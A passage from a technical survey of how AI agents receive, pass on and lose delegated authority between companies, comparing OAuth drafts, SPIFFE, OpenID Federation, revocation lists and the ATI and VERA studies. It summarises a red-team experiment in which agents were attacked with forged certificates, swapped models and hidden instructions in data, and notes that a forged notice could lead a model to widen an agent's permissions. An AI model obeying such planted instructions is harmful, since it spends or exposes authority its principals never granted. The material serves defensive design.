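Asor's draft also uses parent hashes and depth limits, but it builds on a standard OAuth access token format that requires every token to name a subject and an audience. Its verification steps require the relying party to check every signature but don't say which key must have signed a child token. If software accepted any key, a thief with a copy of token 1 could issue a child to themselves, so implementers should add Niyikiza's rule I1. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a July draft from Huawei, deliberately omits the parent hash and recommends a separate key pair for each token. If B's booking agent had different keys for the chairs and the trade fair, a child token from one job would fail under the other job's parent token. But this depends on the agent keeping its keys separate, and the draft lets agents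 reuse a key for a few related tokens. The signature on each request covers the whole chain, so an outsider can't swap tokens in an intercepted request, but the last agent can still choose a different parent before it signs.

Li and colleagues are stricter about consent. Approving an ordinary access token doesn't give Ana's agent permission to delegate. Ana has to approve both the right to delegate and the maximum number of steps. If she refuses the number her agent asked for, the server may not issue a token with a smaller one instead.

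All three drafts are individual proposals, and their authors have an interest in the outcome. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which sells this technique and supplies the draft's reference implementation. Asor's company, Attenu, has its own software library. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026) proposes another chain of narrowing steps. The similarity between the proposals is only mild evidence that the design is right, because Asor's builds directly on Niyikiza's. It is too early to say which of them, if any, will become a standard. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, a July 2026 draft, counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. It also reports that the IETF gave the OAuth group a new charter in June that explicitly covers agents acting for users.

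### Chains made by agents or exchange at a server

Agents that make their own tokens can delegate faster and without depending on a server. An agent that starts ten sub-agents would otherwise need ten exchanges with the server, and all ten would fail if the server was down. With these chains, the agent makes ten signatures instead.

For work between companies, the evidence matters more. With a chain, C can itself check A's signature and each narrowing step, and show the result to a court or an auditor. A's server also doesn't automatically learn which agents received A's authority, or when and where they used it, which Li and colleagues count as a privacy benefit.

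The first argument for a server is that it lets A control who receives its authority. A's server can refuse to let authority pass to the warehouse company W, or to anyone outside a list of approved carriers. In Niyikiza's design, A can limit how many times its authority is passed on, but not to whom. Once Ana's agent holds token 1, it can delegate to any key, including one that an attacker has put in an email. Li and colleagues require the agent to confirm who owns the key through an authenticated channel, but they do not specify how. A can remove the risk by setting the maximum depth to 0, but then the agent cannot delegate at all.

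A server can also stop issuing tokens as soon as A withdraws permission, but a chain works until it expires unless the relying party has a way to learn that A has withdrawn it.

Niyikiza's design also reveals earlier limits to later recipients. Its tokens are not encrypted, and C must read the whole chain to check it, so C can see from token 2 that B had up to €3,000 for customs work, a figure that a server could have left out.

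A server can also translate between vocabularies, though this carries risks. In a chain, however, tool names must match exactly at every step, so A's server has to put `clear_customs` in token 1 before anyone knows which broker will do the work, and the broker has to interpret the name as A does. This requirement is probably the biggest practical obstacle to using such chains between companies that have no agreement.

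Relying parties still need records even when they can check a chain offline. Someone who intercepts a signed call can repeat it for up to about a minute, which is harmless for a price quote but not for a payment. For calls that nobody can undo, Niyikiza requires the relying party to keep a record of the calls it has already accepted. If several systems accept the same chain, they have to share that record, or each signed call has to specify the one system it is for.

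On balance, delegation chains that agents create themselves suit short jobs with many quick delegations, in industries where companies already share a vocabulary. A server is better for a company that wants to decide each time who receives its authority.

### Combining the two

The choice can differ from hop to hop. Li and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, and Asor describes them as halves of one design that differ only in whether a server is in the path. A server that handles every hop already has a record of what each agent received, so the hashes and comparisons are redundant. Without a server, the relying party can use them to work out what each agent received.

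Some designs can keep a server in the path and also give relying parties the chain. Sweeney proposes a protocol with real-time revocation that extends to everything an agent has passed on. Asor suggests that companies could issue chain tokens through such a server. The server could refuse a withdrawn token at once, and the relying party would still check the signatures and the narrowing for itself. The `delegation_chain` record of Liu and colleagues, which the agent can optionally sign, is a milder version of this combination.

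Another combination uses a server only where authority enters a company. B could check the chain from Ana's agent once and exchange it for a local token, so the booking system never handles A's keys. B's booking agent would also keep the original chain and extend it when it hires C, so C would still receive something signed by A. Inside B's own systems, this would be as simple as identity chaining.

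A's server could also hide the €10,000 limit from B and C by issuing a separate root token for each outside job, instead of letting Ana's agent extend its own token to B. The token for the chairs would have a limit of €5,000. Ana's agent would have to contact A's server once per job, but the agents after it could still delegate without doing so.

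## How one organisation comes to trust another's keys

C can check the chain for Ana's chairs only if it already has A's public key, and B can accept a grant from A's authorization server only if it has that server's public key. Reece divides the task of getting such keys into acquisition and binding. Acquisition means obtaining a key that supposedly belongs to an organisation the verifier has never dealt with, and binding means establishing that the key does belong to that organisation.

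Getting another organisation's keys is an engineering problem. If A publishes its keys at a standard address on its website, `a.example`, C can download them immediately, without A needing to know that C exists. The site's web certificate shows that the keys came from whoever controls `a.example`, but not that this is the furniture maker whose chairs are in the container. A fraudster could register `a-furniture.example`, get an equally valid certificate, and publish keys there.

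C could ask a trade association to sign a statement that the key is A's, but then C needs the association's key and a reason to trust it. Every chain of such statements leads back to a key that C accepted for some reason other than a signature. Perhaps somebody at C rang the number on an old invoice, or looked A up in the company register. This is why Reece calls the trust that remains at first contact irreducible, though good infrastructure can make it smaller. C can also demand more evidence before it releases a container than before it quotes a price.

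C has to establish this initial trust only once per organisation. When A replaces its key, it can sign the new key with the old one, so C can use each key to verify the next. But if C started with the fraudster's key, the signatures will still be valid and every later key will also be the fraudster's.

### Exchanging key bundles

SPIFFE is an open-source standard for giving programs identities that other programs can verify. Each trust domain publishes a bundle, which is a file of the public keys that verify its credentials. If C wants to recognise A's agents, C's administrator enters three settings:

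- the web address of A's bundle
- the way to authenticate the server at that address, which can be an ordinary web certificate or a SPIFFE credential
- the name of the trust domain that the keys belong to, `a.example`

The last setting links the name of A's trust domain to the address of its bundle. The bundle doesn't contain that name, so C's software relies on the administrator to have matched the two correctly. After that, the software can keep the keys up to date by itself, checking for a new bundle at the interval A suggests, or about every five minutes if A suggests none. A should publish each new key several intervals before using it.

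A doesn't have to agree to any of this, because the server that publishes a bundle must not require anyone to log in. If A's agents also need to verify C's systems, A's administrator has to enter the same settings for C. SPIFFE's tutorial *Deploying a Federated SPIRE Architecture* adds a step in which administrators register the programs that may communicate with the other domain.

The most important rule for the origin record is that C must keep A's and B's key bundles separate. If C put all the keys in one list, B's server could sign a credential for `spiffe://a.example/freight-agent`, and C's software would find a matching key on the list. C's log would then attribute to A's agent a request that A knew nothing about. The SPIFFE specification therefore forbids merging bundles from different trust domains. C's software must first read the trust domain in the agent's name and then try only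 that domain's keys.

A SPIFFE credential establishes only who is calling. Segat (2026) points out in *Federating Trust Perimeters* that permissions need a separate mechanism. B would therefore still need a grant from A to learn Ana's limit.

### Signed statements that lead to a shared anchor

With SPIFFE, C needs settings for every organisation whose agents it wants to recognise. *OpenID Federation 1.1* (Hedberg, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a finished specification from May, describes a way to rely on a third party instead. The specification uses the term "Trust Anchor" for this organisation, while elsewhere the term means a key.

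Suppose a freight federation, F, is the anchor. A belongs to a shippers' association, S, which belongs to F, and C has accepted F's key. C can then get from F to A as follows:

1. C downloads the statement that A publishes about itself. It contains A's keys and names S as A's superior.
2. C downloads S's statement about itself, which names F as S's superior, and asks S for its statement about A.
3. C asks F for its statement about S.
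4. C checks F's statement about S with the key it already has. That statement contains S's key, which verifies S's statement about A. S's statement contains A's key, which verifies what A published about itself.
5. C applies any rules that F and S have attached to their statements.

C now has a verified copy of A's metadata, which is A's published description of its own servers. The metadata should include the keys that A uses to sign tokens, because Hedberg and colleagues advise against using the federation keys for anything else.

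S bound A's key to the furniture maker when it admitted A, and C relies on S's check instead of doing its own. The chain shows that A belongs to the federation, but the specification by Hedberg and colleagues largely doesn't cover A's reliability or track record, such as whether it pays its customs bills.

F and S can also attach a metadata policy, which applies to the organisation in the statement and to everyone below it. If F allows three signature algorithms and S allows only two of them, A must use one of those two. A superior can also overwrite parts of a member's metadata. This is useful when a member publishes unsafe settings, but it gives S a good deal of power, since S could in principle replace the keys that verify A's tokens. Metadata policies don't cover how much freight Ana's agent may buy.

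In this design, B can't vouch for A's agents because B isn't A's superior. B's superior can enforce this by putting constraints on the chain. *[Federation] Ambiguities in the definition of constraints in Entity Statements*, an implementer's question on the specification's issue tracker, includes code for two kinds of constraint, a maximum number of intermediaries and restrictions on names. If B's association sets the maximum to zero in its statement about B, no valid chain can run through B to another organisation. The implementer wasn't sure they had read the rules correctly, which is a little worrying because two companies that read them differently will disagree about which chains are valid.

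The design is in use, though not mainly for agents. Segat reports that Italy's digital identity wallets rely on a national anchor, and that banks in Brazil's open banking scheme check a company's chain before giving it a customer's data.

### A certificate authority for each organisation

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), each organisation runs its own certificate authority, a service that signs certificates linking its agents to their keys. Two organisations exchange their authorities' public keys before the first request. They don't need to share an anchor or anything else.

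A certificate contains the agent's identifier (a hash of its public key), its organisation, its role, the issuer and its validity dates. The receiving organisation checks the certificate's signature and dates, and that the agent signed the request with the key that matches its identifier. It also checks that the issuing authority belongs to the organisation named in the certificate. If B's authority certified "A's freight agent", C would refuse the certificate, even though C accepts B's authority for B's own agents.

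This serves the same purpose as keeping SPIFFE bundles separate. It also limits the damage if an attacker takes over B's authority, because they can create fake agents for B but not for A.

ATI is a complete architecture around these certificates, with five layers of checks that run outside the agent's model:

- **Identity:** the agent has signed the request with its own key.
- **Trust:** its certificate passes the checks just described, and nobody has revoked it.
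- **Attestation:** the agent is running the approved model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions).
- **Policy:** each call to a tool is within the rules.
- **Accountability:** a signed, hash-linked log records every action that the other layers allowed.

The attestation layer in the experiment checks only the agent that is about to answer a request, but the software package that Nguyen and Husain released can also check the agent that sent it. A's certificate authority can record the approved model, tools and prompt in the agent's token, and the computer that runs the agent then has to sign a report of what it is running. B could use this to refuse Ana's agent if someone had swapped its model, which neither its key nor its certificate would reveal. But an attacker who controls A's computer can falsify the report.

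### The ATI experiment

Nguyen and Husain simulated a federation of eight organisations, each with the same five agents, modelled on university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They ran 14 kinds of attack in two of the organisations. They tried each attack in five wordings on five language models and ran each combination three times, for 75 trials per attack. They began with no checks and added the first four layers one at a time. Five judge models then voted on whether the system had stopped each attempt.

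The share of attacks that failed rose from 43% to 84%. For three of the attacks, Nguyen and Husain ran only the test without checks and the one with the decisive layer, and worked out the remaining figures from the design. Without those three, the share rose from 40% to 80%. These are some of the individual results:

| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all four layers | Layer that stops it |
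|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider with no key asks for a student's grades | 20% | 100% | identity |
| A certificate comes from an authority outside the federation | 53% | 100% | trust |
| An authority certifies another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% | trust |
| Someone secretly swaps the agent's model | 0% | 100% | attestation |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% | policy |
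| Data that the agent reads contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% | none |

The overall figure depends heavily on which attacks were tested, and most of those have a check designed to stop them, so the results for individual attacks are more useful. When an authority vouched for another organisation's agent and nothing checked for this, the attack succeeded a quarter of the time and failed otherwise only because the model refused. Two of the five models never resisted the hidden instructions, while another resisted them in 93% of trials. All five, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were small or old by late-2026 standards. Newer models would probably refuse more often, but the identity and trust checks don't depend on the model.

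The smaller differences are less certain because results for attacks that no layer targets still changed by 10 to 25 percentage points between runs, and four of the five judges were also among the models under test. Ordinary work succeeded in 91% of trials without the checks and 92% with them, and the checks took about 0.17 milliseconds per request.

For delegation between companies, the larger problem is that the prototype never had one organisation verify the certificate of another's agent when a request passed between them, which B has to do with Ana's agent. All eight organisations ran inside one program. The prototype checked the sender's key and certificate only once, when a request first entered the federation, and it attested only the first agent that the request reached. It applied the policy rules to every tool call, but when the request moved on to a second organisation, the only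 further check on entry was whether anyone had revoked the partner. Nguyen and Husain say that a real deployment would send the certificate and signature with every hop.

The prototype also needed no delegation tokens, because a single program could identify where each request had started, whereas A, B and C have no such program. The prototype's main rule for outsiders was that they could read another organisation's records but never change them. That rule would be useless to a carrier, since every booking changes B's records.

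### Why trust doesn't pass through a partner

Trust between organisations isn't transitive. B accepts A's keys and C accepts B's, but this doesn't mean C accepts A's agents. If A's freight agent contacts C directly, C can't verify its credential, because A signed it and C has no keys on file for A. If B signs the credential instead, C refuses it because B may vouch only for its own agents. B can still send its own booking agent to C, as it does for the customs job.

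It is mostly good that C does not automatically trust A just because B does. B may accept A because A has paid it a deposit, which gives C no protection. If trust did pass along, C would have to admit every customer that B admits, and every supplier that those customers admit, and its security would depend on the most careless organisation in that network.

C's administrator could still choose B as the source of A's keys, because SPIFFE lets a server in one trust domain publish another domain's key bundle. But B could then replace A's keys with its own, and C would accept identities signed by B as those of A's agents. C could rely on its evidence about A only as far as it trusts B, which is roughly the case when tokens are exchanged at each border. This might be acceptable for jobs that B brings to C, since C depends on B for those anyway.

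Under a shared anchor, C can accept A's agents even though nobody at C has heard of A, because C chose to accept F and A joined through S. B's opinion of A doesn't matter. C can also recognise A's agents and still refuse to do business with them.

### Counting the agreements

If each pair of n organisations makes its own agreement, they need n(n − 1)/2 agreements, each involving two sets of keys. With one shared anchor, each organisation enrols once, so they need n enrolments, plus a few more if there are associations between the organisations and the anchor.

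| Organisations | Agreements in pairs | Enrolments with one anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8, as in the ATI simulation | 28 | 8 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 1,000 |

This overstates the case for an anchor, because most companies never deal with most others. If A uses 12 carriers, it needs 12 agreements, however many carriers exist. It probably already has a contract with each, and exchanging keys adds little work. An anchor is much more useful when partners change often or an agent picks them partway through a job, as when B's booking agent looks for a customs broker.

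An anchor also concentrates risk, because a thief who got F's key could introduce false members to everyone. Somebody has to run F, decide whom it admits and guard its key. The members have to agree on who does this, which may be hard if they compete with each other. An organisation can belong to several federations, so an industry doesn't have to settle on one.

Segat thinks neither approach is good enough for agents, because an agent's owner can't predict which services it will need. Someone has to set up pairwise agreements in advance, and OpenID Federation requires a common anchor. Segat proposes adding a distributed ledger to SPIFFE. The ledger, a record that many parties keep copies of, would hold the organisations' keys and the federation's membership. This would help with acquisition and make it hard to replace a key without anyone noticing. Somebody would still have to do the binding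 by deciding that the entry for "A" belongs to the furniture maker.

### Reusing existing standards or starting again

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes building on what companies already have. It treats an agent as a workload (a running program) that consults a language model in a loop. Like any other workload, the agent needs an identifier, a short-lived credential tied to a key, and permission from whoever it acts for. SPIFFE and the IETF's WIMSE work can supply the identifier and the credential, and OAuth can supply the permission.

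Kasselman and colleagues mainly argue that people who design something new for agents often don't know about existing solutions, so they duplicate work and produce systems that can't work together. They add that using the existing standards first would show where the real gaps are. The WIMSE group has since adopted their proposal and replaced it with a working-group draft called AIMS (Agent Identity Management System). The proposal's authors come from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Okta and OpenAI. Several also work on the standards it reuses, so they know those standards well and have some interest in keeping them.

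In *AAuth Protocol*, an individual draft from September, Hardt (2026) argues for a new protocol, and the argument carries some weight because Hardt's name is on the OAuth 2.0 standard. Each authorization server gives an OAuth program a separate name that no other server recognises. This worked when developers could register a program with a few services in advance, but an agent discovers services while it works and may need a decision about its permissions long after the user has gone. Hardt also objects that OAuth's tokens are normally bearer tokens and that the service receiving them never proves its identity. In Hardt's view, fixing these problems within OAuth would break existing systems and make the protocol unrecognisable.

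SPIFFE's specification lists federation between companies as one of its main uses, so Hardt's criticism that SPIFFE and WIMSE operate within a single company's trust domain is too strong. It is fair to object that an administrator has to configure each partner beforehand.

In AAuth, every agent has its own key, and a "person server" represents the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose A runs the person server for its staff. When Ana's agent first wants to book with B, A's person server contacts B's authorization server, which finds A's keys at a standard address on A's website. That settles acquisition without any registration. B's server can then handle the binding in several ways:

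- It may recognise A's server from an existing contract.
- It may ask Ana to log in to her account at B and confirm that A's server represents her. B then accepts that server's requests on her behalf from then on.
- It may ask for payment before it issues any tokens.
- It may decide that the information A's server supplies about Ana is enough.

Asking Ana to log in works well for B, because B already knows her and she knows which server is hers. It takes one login and no work from either company's administrators. It works less well for C, where Ana has no account. C might accept payment instead, which doesn't identify A but may matter more to a customs broker. Hardt says a person server provides continuity, meaning evidence that this is the same person as before, but not proof of anyone's legal identity.

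When B hires C, AAuth also requires B's booking agent to go back to A's person server for a token addressed to C. C therefore receives a statement of whom the work is for, signed on A's side. This is better evidence than C gets from identity chaining, which gives it only B's own claim. However, A's server has to be available at every new hop, and it sees every service involved in the job.

The design also gives up the delegation chain and the rule that each hop's permission must be narrower than the one before. AAuth's access tokens contain no chain, so C can't see how the job reached it. The narrowing rule would block ordinary requests like the one in Hardt's example, where a flight-booking service asks a payment processor to charge a card, which the traveller's agent could not have done itself. AAuth therefore has the person server judge each hop against the job as a whole. This is reasonable,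 but C has to trust that judgement instead of comparing the permissions itself.

The two proposals could be used together, since Hardt expects services to put AAuth in front of the OAuth systems they already run. A and B have a contract and could exchange keys directly, so the existing standards are probably enough for them. AAuth is more useful when an agent contacts a company that doesn't know its owner, but it is still an individual draft, and the companies on both sides would have to adopt it.

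## Withdrawing authority after it has been passed on

Suppose A cancels the order for the chairs at 9:25 and withdraws the grant it gave Ana's agent. At 9:30, C's clearance agent is about to clear the container. Its chain of tokens expires at 10:00, and C last received an update from A at 9:15. C has the same tokens, keys and records as it would have if A had withdrawn nothing, so its software will produce the same result.

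A relying party that never calls the originating organisation can't learn of a withdrawal made since its last update. Better signatures don't help, because the signatures it checks are still genuine after the withdrawal. Reece wants relying parties to decide without such calls but also to learn of withdrawals in time, and calls reconciling the two "a central tension". Reece's compromise is to set a maximum age for a relying party's information, after which the relying party refuses requests.

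### The exposure window

The exposure window is the longest time for which C may go on accepting authority that A has withdrawn. It depends on three quantities:

- L, the time left until the token expires
- M, the greatest age at which C still relies on status data, meaning A's statements about which tokens are valid
- d, the delivery delay between A's decision and the first status data that include it

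The last data without the withdrawal can date from as late as d after the decision, and C may rely on them for another M. The token may expire before that. So

exposure window = min(L, M + d)

Suppose A publishes a signed status list every hour and needs two minutes to add a withdrawal. If C fetches each new list as soon as it is due, M is about an hour. If C instead keeps each list for an hour after downloading it, C can download a list that is 59 minutes old and rely on it until it is almost two hours old. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) recommends the second method because it spreads out the downloads, and describes the first as suitable for critical uses.

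For a token that A withdraws just after issuing it, the exposure window is:

| Token lifetime | No status data | Hourly list, replaced when the next is due | Hourly list, kept for an hour after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| One day | 24 hours | 1 hour 2 minutes | about 2 hours |

A revocation list published hourly is of little use for a five-minute token, which usually expires before the next list comes out. For a one-day token, it removes at least 21 hours of exposure.

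*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a paper on withdrawing agents' authority, suggests estimating how much an agent could do by multiplying the window by the rate at which the agent acts. At ten calls a minute, an agent could make 50 calls in five minutes and 620 in 62 minutes.

The formula holds only if C refuses requests when its data are too old. If A's server is down and C can't get a new list, C has to stop the work or accept a longer window. Reece suggests setting a stricter limit for actions with more serious consequences.

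### Short lifetimes and status lists

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire quickly. Niyikiza leaves withdrawing individual tokens out of the design and recommends short lifetimes. This puts more load on A's server and on the agents. Since no token in a chain may expire later than its parent, if the first token lasts five minutes, Ana's agent has to fetch a new one every five minutes, and every agent below it has to pass on a new token too. If A's server is down for longer than that, the job stops. A learns from the renewals that the agent is still working, but not necessarily where.

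Status lists let A issue longer-lived tokens. The design by Looker and colleagues has IETF approval and is in final editing. A's server gives each token a position in a list of bits, and writes that position and the list's web address into the token. The bit is 0 if the token is valid and 1 if A has withdrawn it. With two bits per token, the list can also mark a token as suspended. A signs and publishes the whole list. C downloads it, checks the signature and looks up the token's position. At one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes, and it compresses well if A has withdrawn only a few.

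A can see that C has downloaded the list but not which token C is checking. A shorter list gives C less privacy, so the protection is weak when A is a furniture maker with a dozen live tokens. A could also give each token its own list, so that each download reveals which token is being checked. Relying parties that check many tokens could notice this, but C probably sees too few of A's tokens to do so. Having a third party host the list hides C's downloads from A.

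### Pushed events and live queries

A can also send notice of a withdrawal as soon as it happens. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved as a final specification, is a standard set of signed messages for this. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event, such as the end of a session, a changed credential or a device that no longer meets security rules.

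None of the eight events is specifically for a withdrawn delegation. A could report that Ana's session has ended, but that might also stop work she still wants done. The event for a change to a token's claims is a closer fit. It identifies one token and gives the new values, so A could use it to lower a limit from €10,000 to €3,000 without ending the job. But A and C would have to agree on how such a change affects tokens that agents have already made from that one.

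Events also require A and C to set up a connection in advance, which is awkward when B picks C partway through a job. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) is meant to make setup easier by narrowing the technical choices. The profile isn't final, and the working group decided in September to revise the text and restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

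If C hears nothing, either A has withdrawn nothing or the connection has failed. C therefore has to test the connection regularly and refuse requests if the tests fail for too long. The longest silence that C tolerates then replaces M in the formula. Even a working system may be slow. *IETF CRE12 COMMENT*, a message to the OAuth group's mailing list, puts the delay in Microsoft's version at up to 15 minutes for urgent events and a day for policy changes. These figures are second-hand and cover only one company's product, but they suggest that "real time" can mean minutes.

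With a live query, C checks the token with A's server before each action. C can then act on a revoked token only if A revokes it between the server's reply and C's action. Live queries also bring back all the drawbacks of calling the origin that Reece wanted to avoid.

| Remedy | Exposure window | If A's servers go down | What A learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens | up to 5 minutes | work stops within 5 minutes | that the agent is still working |
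| Hourly status list | about 1 to 2 hours | work stops once the list is too old | that C uses the list |
| Pushed events | the delivery delay, or the longest silence C tolerates if the connection fails | work stops after that silence | that C wants news of A's tokens |
| Live query | almost none | work stops at once | each use of the token |

C can combine these, for example by checking a status list for routine calls and making a live query for the few irreversible ones.

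### Local tokens that outlive the grant

None of this helps A if the relying party holds a token that A didn't issue. B's server gives Ana's agent a token in exchange for A's grant, and that token works until the expiry time B chose. A's server can't cancel the token and may have no record of it. Marking the grant as withdrawn achieves nothing, because B has already used it and it expired after a minute.

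To prevent this, B's server has to record which grant each of its tokens came from, follow A's status data and cancel any token whose grant A has withdrawn. The delays add up along the chain. If B follows an hourly list from A, and C follows an hourly list from B, with two minutes to publish each, A's withdrawal can take 2 hours and 4 minutes to reach C.

OAuth's existing revocation standard, RFC 7009, cancels one token at a time, leaves sub-agents' tokens valid and has no way to notify other parties, according to Chen and Su's *Authorization revocation* (2026), a draft that lapsed in October.

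### Cascading along a chain

Cascading revocation means that withdrawing one delegation also ends every delegation that depends on it. This is easier when C receives the whole chain and can check the status of every token in it. If A withdraws token 1, tokens 2 and 3 fail as well, but if B withdraws token 3, the first two still work. Niyikiza suggests that a later document could define such a scheme. The relying party would enforce it, so A's server wouldn't have to track tokens that agents make further down the chain, and an agent's unrelated delegations would survive. But Ana's agent and B's agent would each need somewhere to publish their withdrawals.

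Withdrawing authority would also be slower than some people want. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, the July draft, finds no existing standard that can cancel a whole tree of delegations in under a second.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes earlier work on "heartbeat-bound" credentials, which require a parent agent to prove at regular intervals that it is still active. If the proofs stop, the agents below it lose their authority. A can therefore stop a whole tree of agents by stopping the one at the top, but a crash or network failure there would also stop the whole tree.

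### An agent with two sources of authority

A cascading withdrawal can also remove permissions that another delegation still supports. Suppose A's freight agent and returns agent have each authorised C's tariff agent, which looks up customs codes, to read A's product data. The tariff agent has passed this permission to another company's translation agent. A now withdraws only the freight agent's delegation.

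A simple cascade cancels the tariff and translation agents, even though the returns agent still authorises both. If the freight agent had been their only source of authority, a cascade that stopped at the edge of A's own systems would wrongly leave the agents at the other companies active.

VERA treats each delegation as an edge in a graph that starts from trust anchors. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it. Write reach(G) for the agents that have such a path in the graph G. Withdrawing edge e should then cancel

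reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

where the backslash means "without". These are the agents whose every path used the withdrawn delegation. In the example there are none, so both agents keep working.

If A withdraws the freight agent's and the returns agent's delegations together, the software has to remove both edges before it looks for paths. If it checks each withdrawal separately, it finds the other path still in place and cancels no agent's authority. Checking them separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of roughly 40,000 randomly generated cases.

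Liu, Yu and Jiang also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, some agent had more than one source of authority. They replayed 1,960 withdrawals from these runs:

| Method | Withdrawals that cancelled exactly the right agents |
|---|---|
| VERA's edge revocation | 100% |
| Simple cascade | 35.7% |
| Cascade within one organisation | 49.0% |

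VERA scored perfectly because its own definition was the standard, so the score mostly confirms that the software works. The other figures suggest that shared agents are common enough to matter, but Liu, Yu and Jiang chose the workflows themselves, and real delegations between companies may differ.

C can check the result without asking a central server. For each agent that keeps its authority, C receives a signed path with no withdrawn edges. For each agent that loses it, C receives a complete list of the delegations that agent had accepted, signed by the agent's own organisation, so that nobody can hide a surviving path. With 2,000 agents, the check took about half a second, and C would run it once per update, not on every call. The proof was still about two-thirds the size of the full graph, so it would reveal a good deal about who works with whom. VERA also doesn't notify organisations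 of a withdrawal, so the exposure window remains.

### What C should do with the chairs

B has its own contract with C, under which C clears goods for B's customers and bills B. When A withdraws Ana's grant, C's clearance agent still has a path from B, so VERA's rule would keep the agent active. The agent should stay active, but not for this task. The contract covers what C does for B and who pays. It can't give C a right to A's chairs, because B has no such right of its own to pass on.

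Clearing the chairs requires both B's order and A's permission, so losing either should end the task. Liu, Yu and Jiang say their rule covers only cases where one path is enough, and that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule. Under Reece's requirement, which fits better here, an action needs both the agent's authority and the principal's entitlement to the thing it affects.

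| C's next action | What it needs | After A's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Clear A's chairs | B's order and A's permission | stop |
| Clear spare parts that B owns | B's order | continue |
| Bill B for work already done on the chairs | the contract between B and C | continue |

The answer would change if A had separately authorised B to clear any container B carries for A. C could then rely on either authorisation, and the task could continue after Ana's grant ended. A practical test is whether the remaining authorisation would have been enough to start the task. If A still wants the chairs and is withdrawing the grant only because Ana has left the company, it should issue a replacement before withdrawing hers.

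### Work that is half done

A withdrawal can arrive when C has started but not finished. In their November survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that what a withdrawal can prevent depends on how far the operation has gone. If C hasn't sent the customs declaration, it can decide not to. Cancelling the agent's token doesn't cancel a declaration that C has already sent; only the customs office can do that. If the office has already charged a fee, a refund may be possible. Nobody can take back information that C has disclosed.

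Withdrawal is hardest to handle when the outcome of an action is unknown. Suppose C's agent sends the declaration at 9:24, the connection fails before a reply arrives, and A withdraws the grant a minute later. C is not allowed to send the declaration again, and Reece forbids using the same approval for a blind retry. As with a lost payment confirmation, C should count the €1,800 fee as spent until the customs office tells it what happened.

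Ordinary software can give each request a fixed number so that the receiving service can recognise and ignore repeats. Zhou and Zhang warn that this may fail with agents. After a timeout, an agent may change its plan and split the request in two or use another tool, so the service won't recognise the repeat.

Undoing work also takes authority. If A's withdrawal ends every permission at once, C can't cancel the declaration or pay to store the chairs, and the container may sit at the port incurring charges. A would do better to leave C a narrow permission to cancel, store and return the goods, with its own spending limit and expiry time.

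A and C may still disagree about who pays for work that C did during the exposure window. C can defend itself by keeping the signed status list it relied on, which shows what A had published at the time. However, Looker and colleagues advise relying parties to delete old lists and the token's position in them, to protect privacy. They allow an issuer to answer queries about a token's status at a past time, but advise against offering this without a strong reason. A possible dispute between two companies over a customs fee is probably a strong enough reason to offer it.

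## Choosing an agent's limits and asking a human to approve

A relying party can only enforce limits that somebody has already chosen. For a conventional program, developers can choose them by reading the code, which contains every kind of call the program makes. Ana's agent starts from a goal, such as getting the chairs to a customer near Hamburg by Friday, and works out the steps as it goes, so A has to set the agent's limits before anyone knows what those steps will be.

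The job doesn't have one smallest set of permissions either, because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, different ways of reaching the same goal can need different permissions. An agent that fills in a customs form itself only needs permission to read the order, but if it uses an online translation service, it also needs permission to send the order to another company.

### The same call in two situations

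Suppose B is carrying the chairs to Hamburg for €5,000 when a strike closes the port. B can take them through Rotterdam for another €900, and Ana would want that. On another job, Hamburg is open with a short queue, and the agent pays €900 for the Rotterdam route to deliver a day earlier than anyone needs. Both times, the agent calls B's `change_route` tool with the same port and the same price.

| Limit on the agent | Hamburg is closed | Hamburg has a short queue |
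|---|---|---|
| Hamburg only | B refuses, and the chairs are stuck | B refuses, rightly |
| Any port, up to €1,000 extra | the agent reroutes, rightly | the agent wastes €900 |
| Another port only if B confirms that Hamburg is closed | the agent reroutes, rightly | B refuses, rightly |

Adjusting the amount or the list of ports can't fix the first two limits, because the calls are identical and only the circumstances differ. The third limit works here because somebody thought of closed ports in advance. It would fail if the port stayed open but its only working crane broke down. A also has to take B's word that the port is closed, even though B earns the €900.

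### Fixed profiles

The simplest method is a fixed profile, a set of permissions that an administrator writes once for each type of agent. B's rule for outside agents is an example. The owner can show the profile to other companies, and no email that the agent reads can change it. But one profile has to cover every job that type of agent does, so it's usually too wide for ordinary jobs or too narrow for unusual ones.

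### Permissions that a model derives from the task

A language model can instead read each task and choose permissions for it. Zhou and Zhang's survey covers several systems that derive permissions from a task or a plan. Conseca derives a policy from context that someone has marked as trusted. MiniScope selects permissions that cover a proposed plan. El Helou and colleagues issue tokens whose scopes best match the task in meaning. For Ana's job, such a system might allow bookings and route changes but not insurance.

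If the model chooses the limits before the agent has read anything from outside, an attacker's email can't influence the choice, though the model also has no information about the strike. DRIFT, another system in the survey, can revise its constraints while the agent works, so a system like it could respond to the strike. But news of the strike would arrive as text from outside, as an attack would. A forged notice that Hamburg has closed could lead the model itself to widen the agent's permissions.

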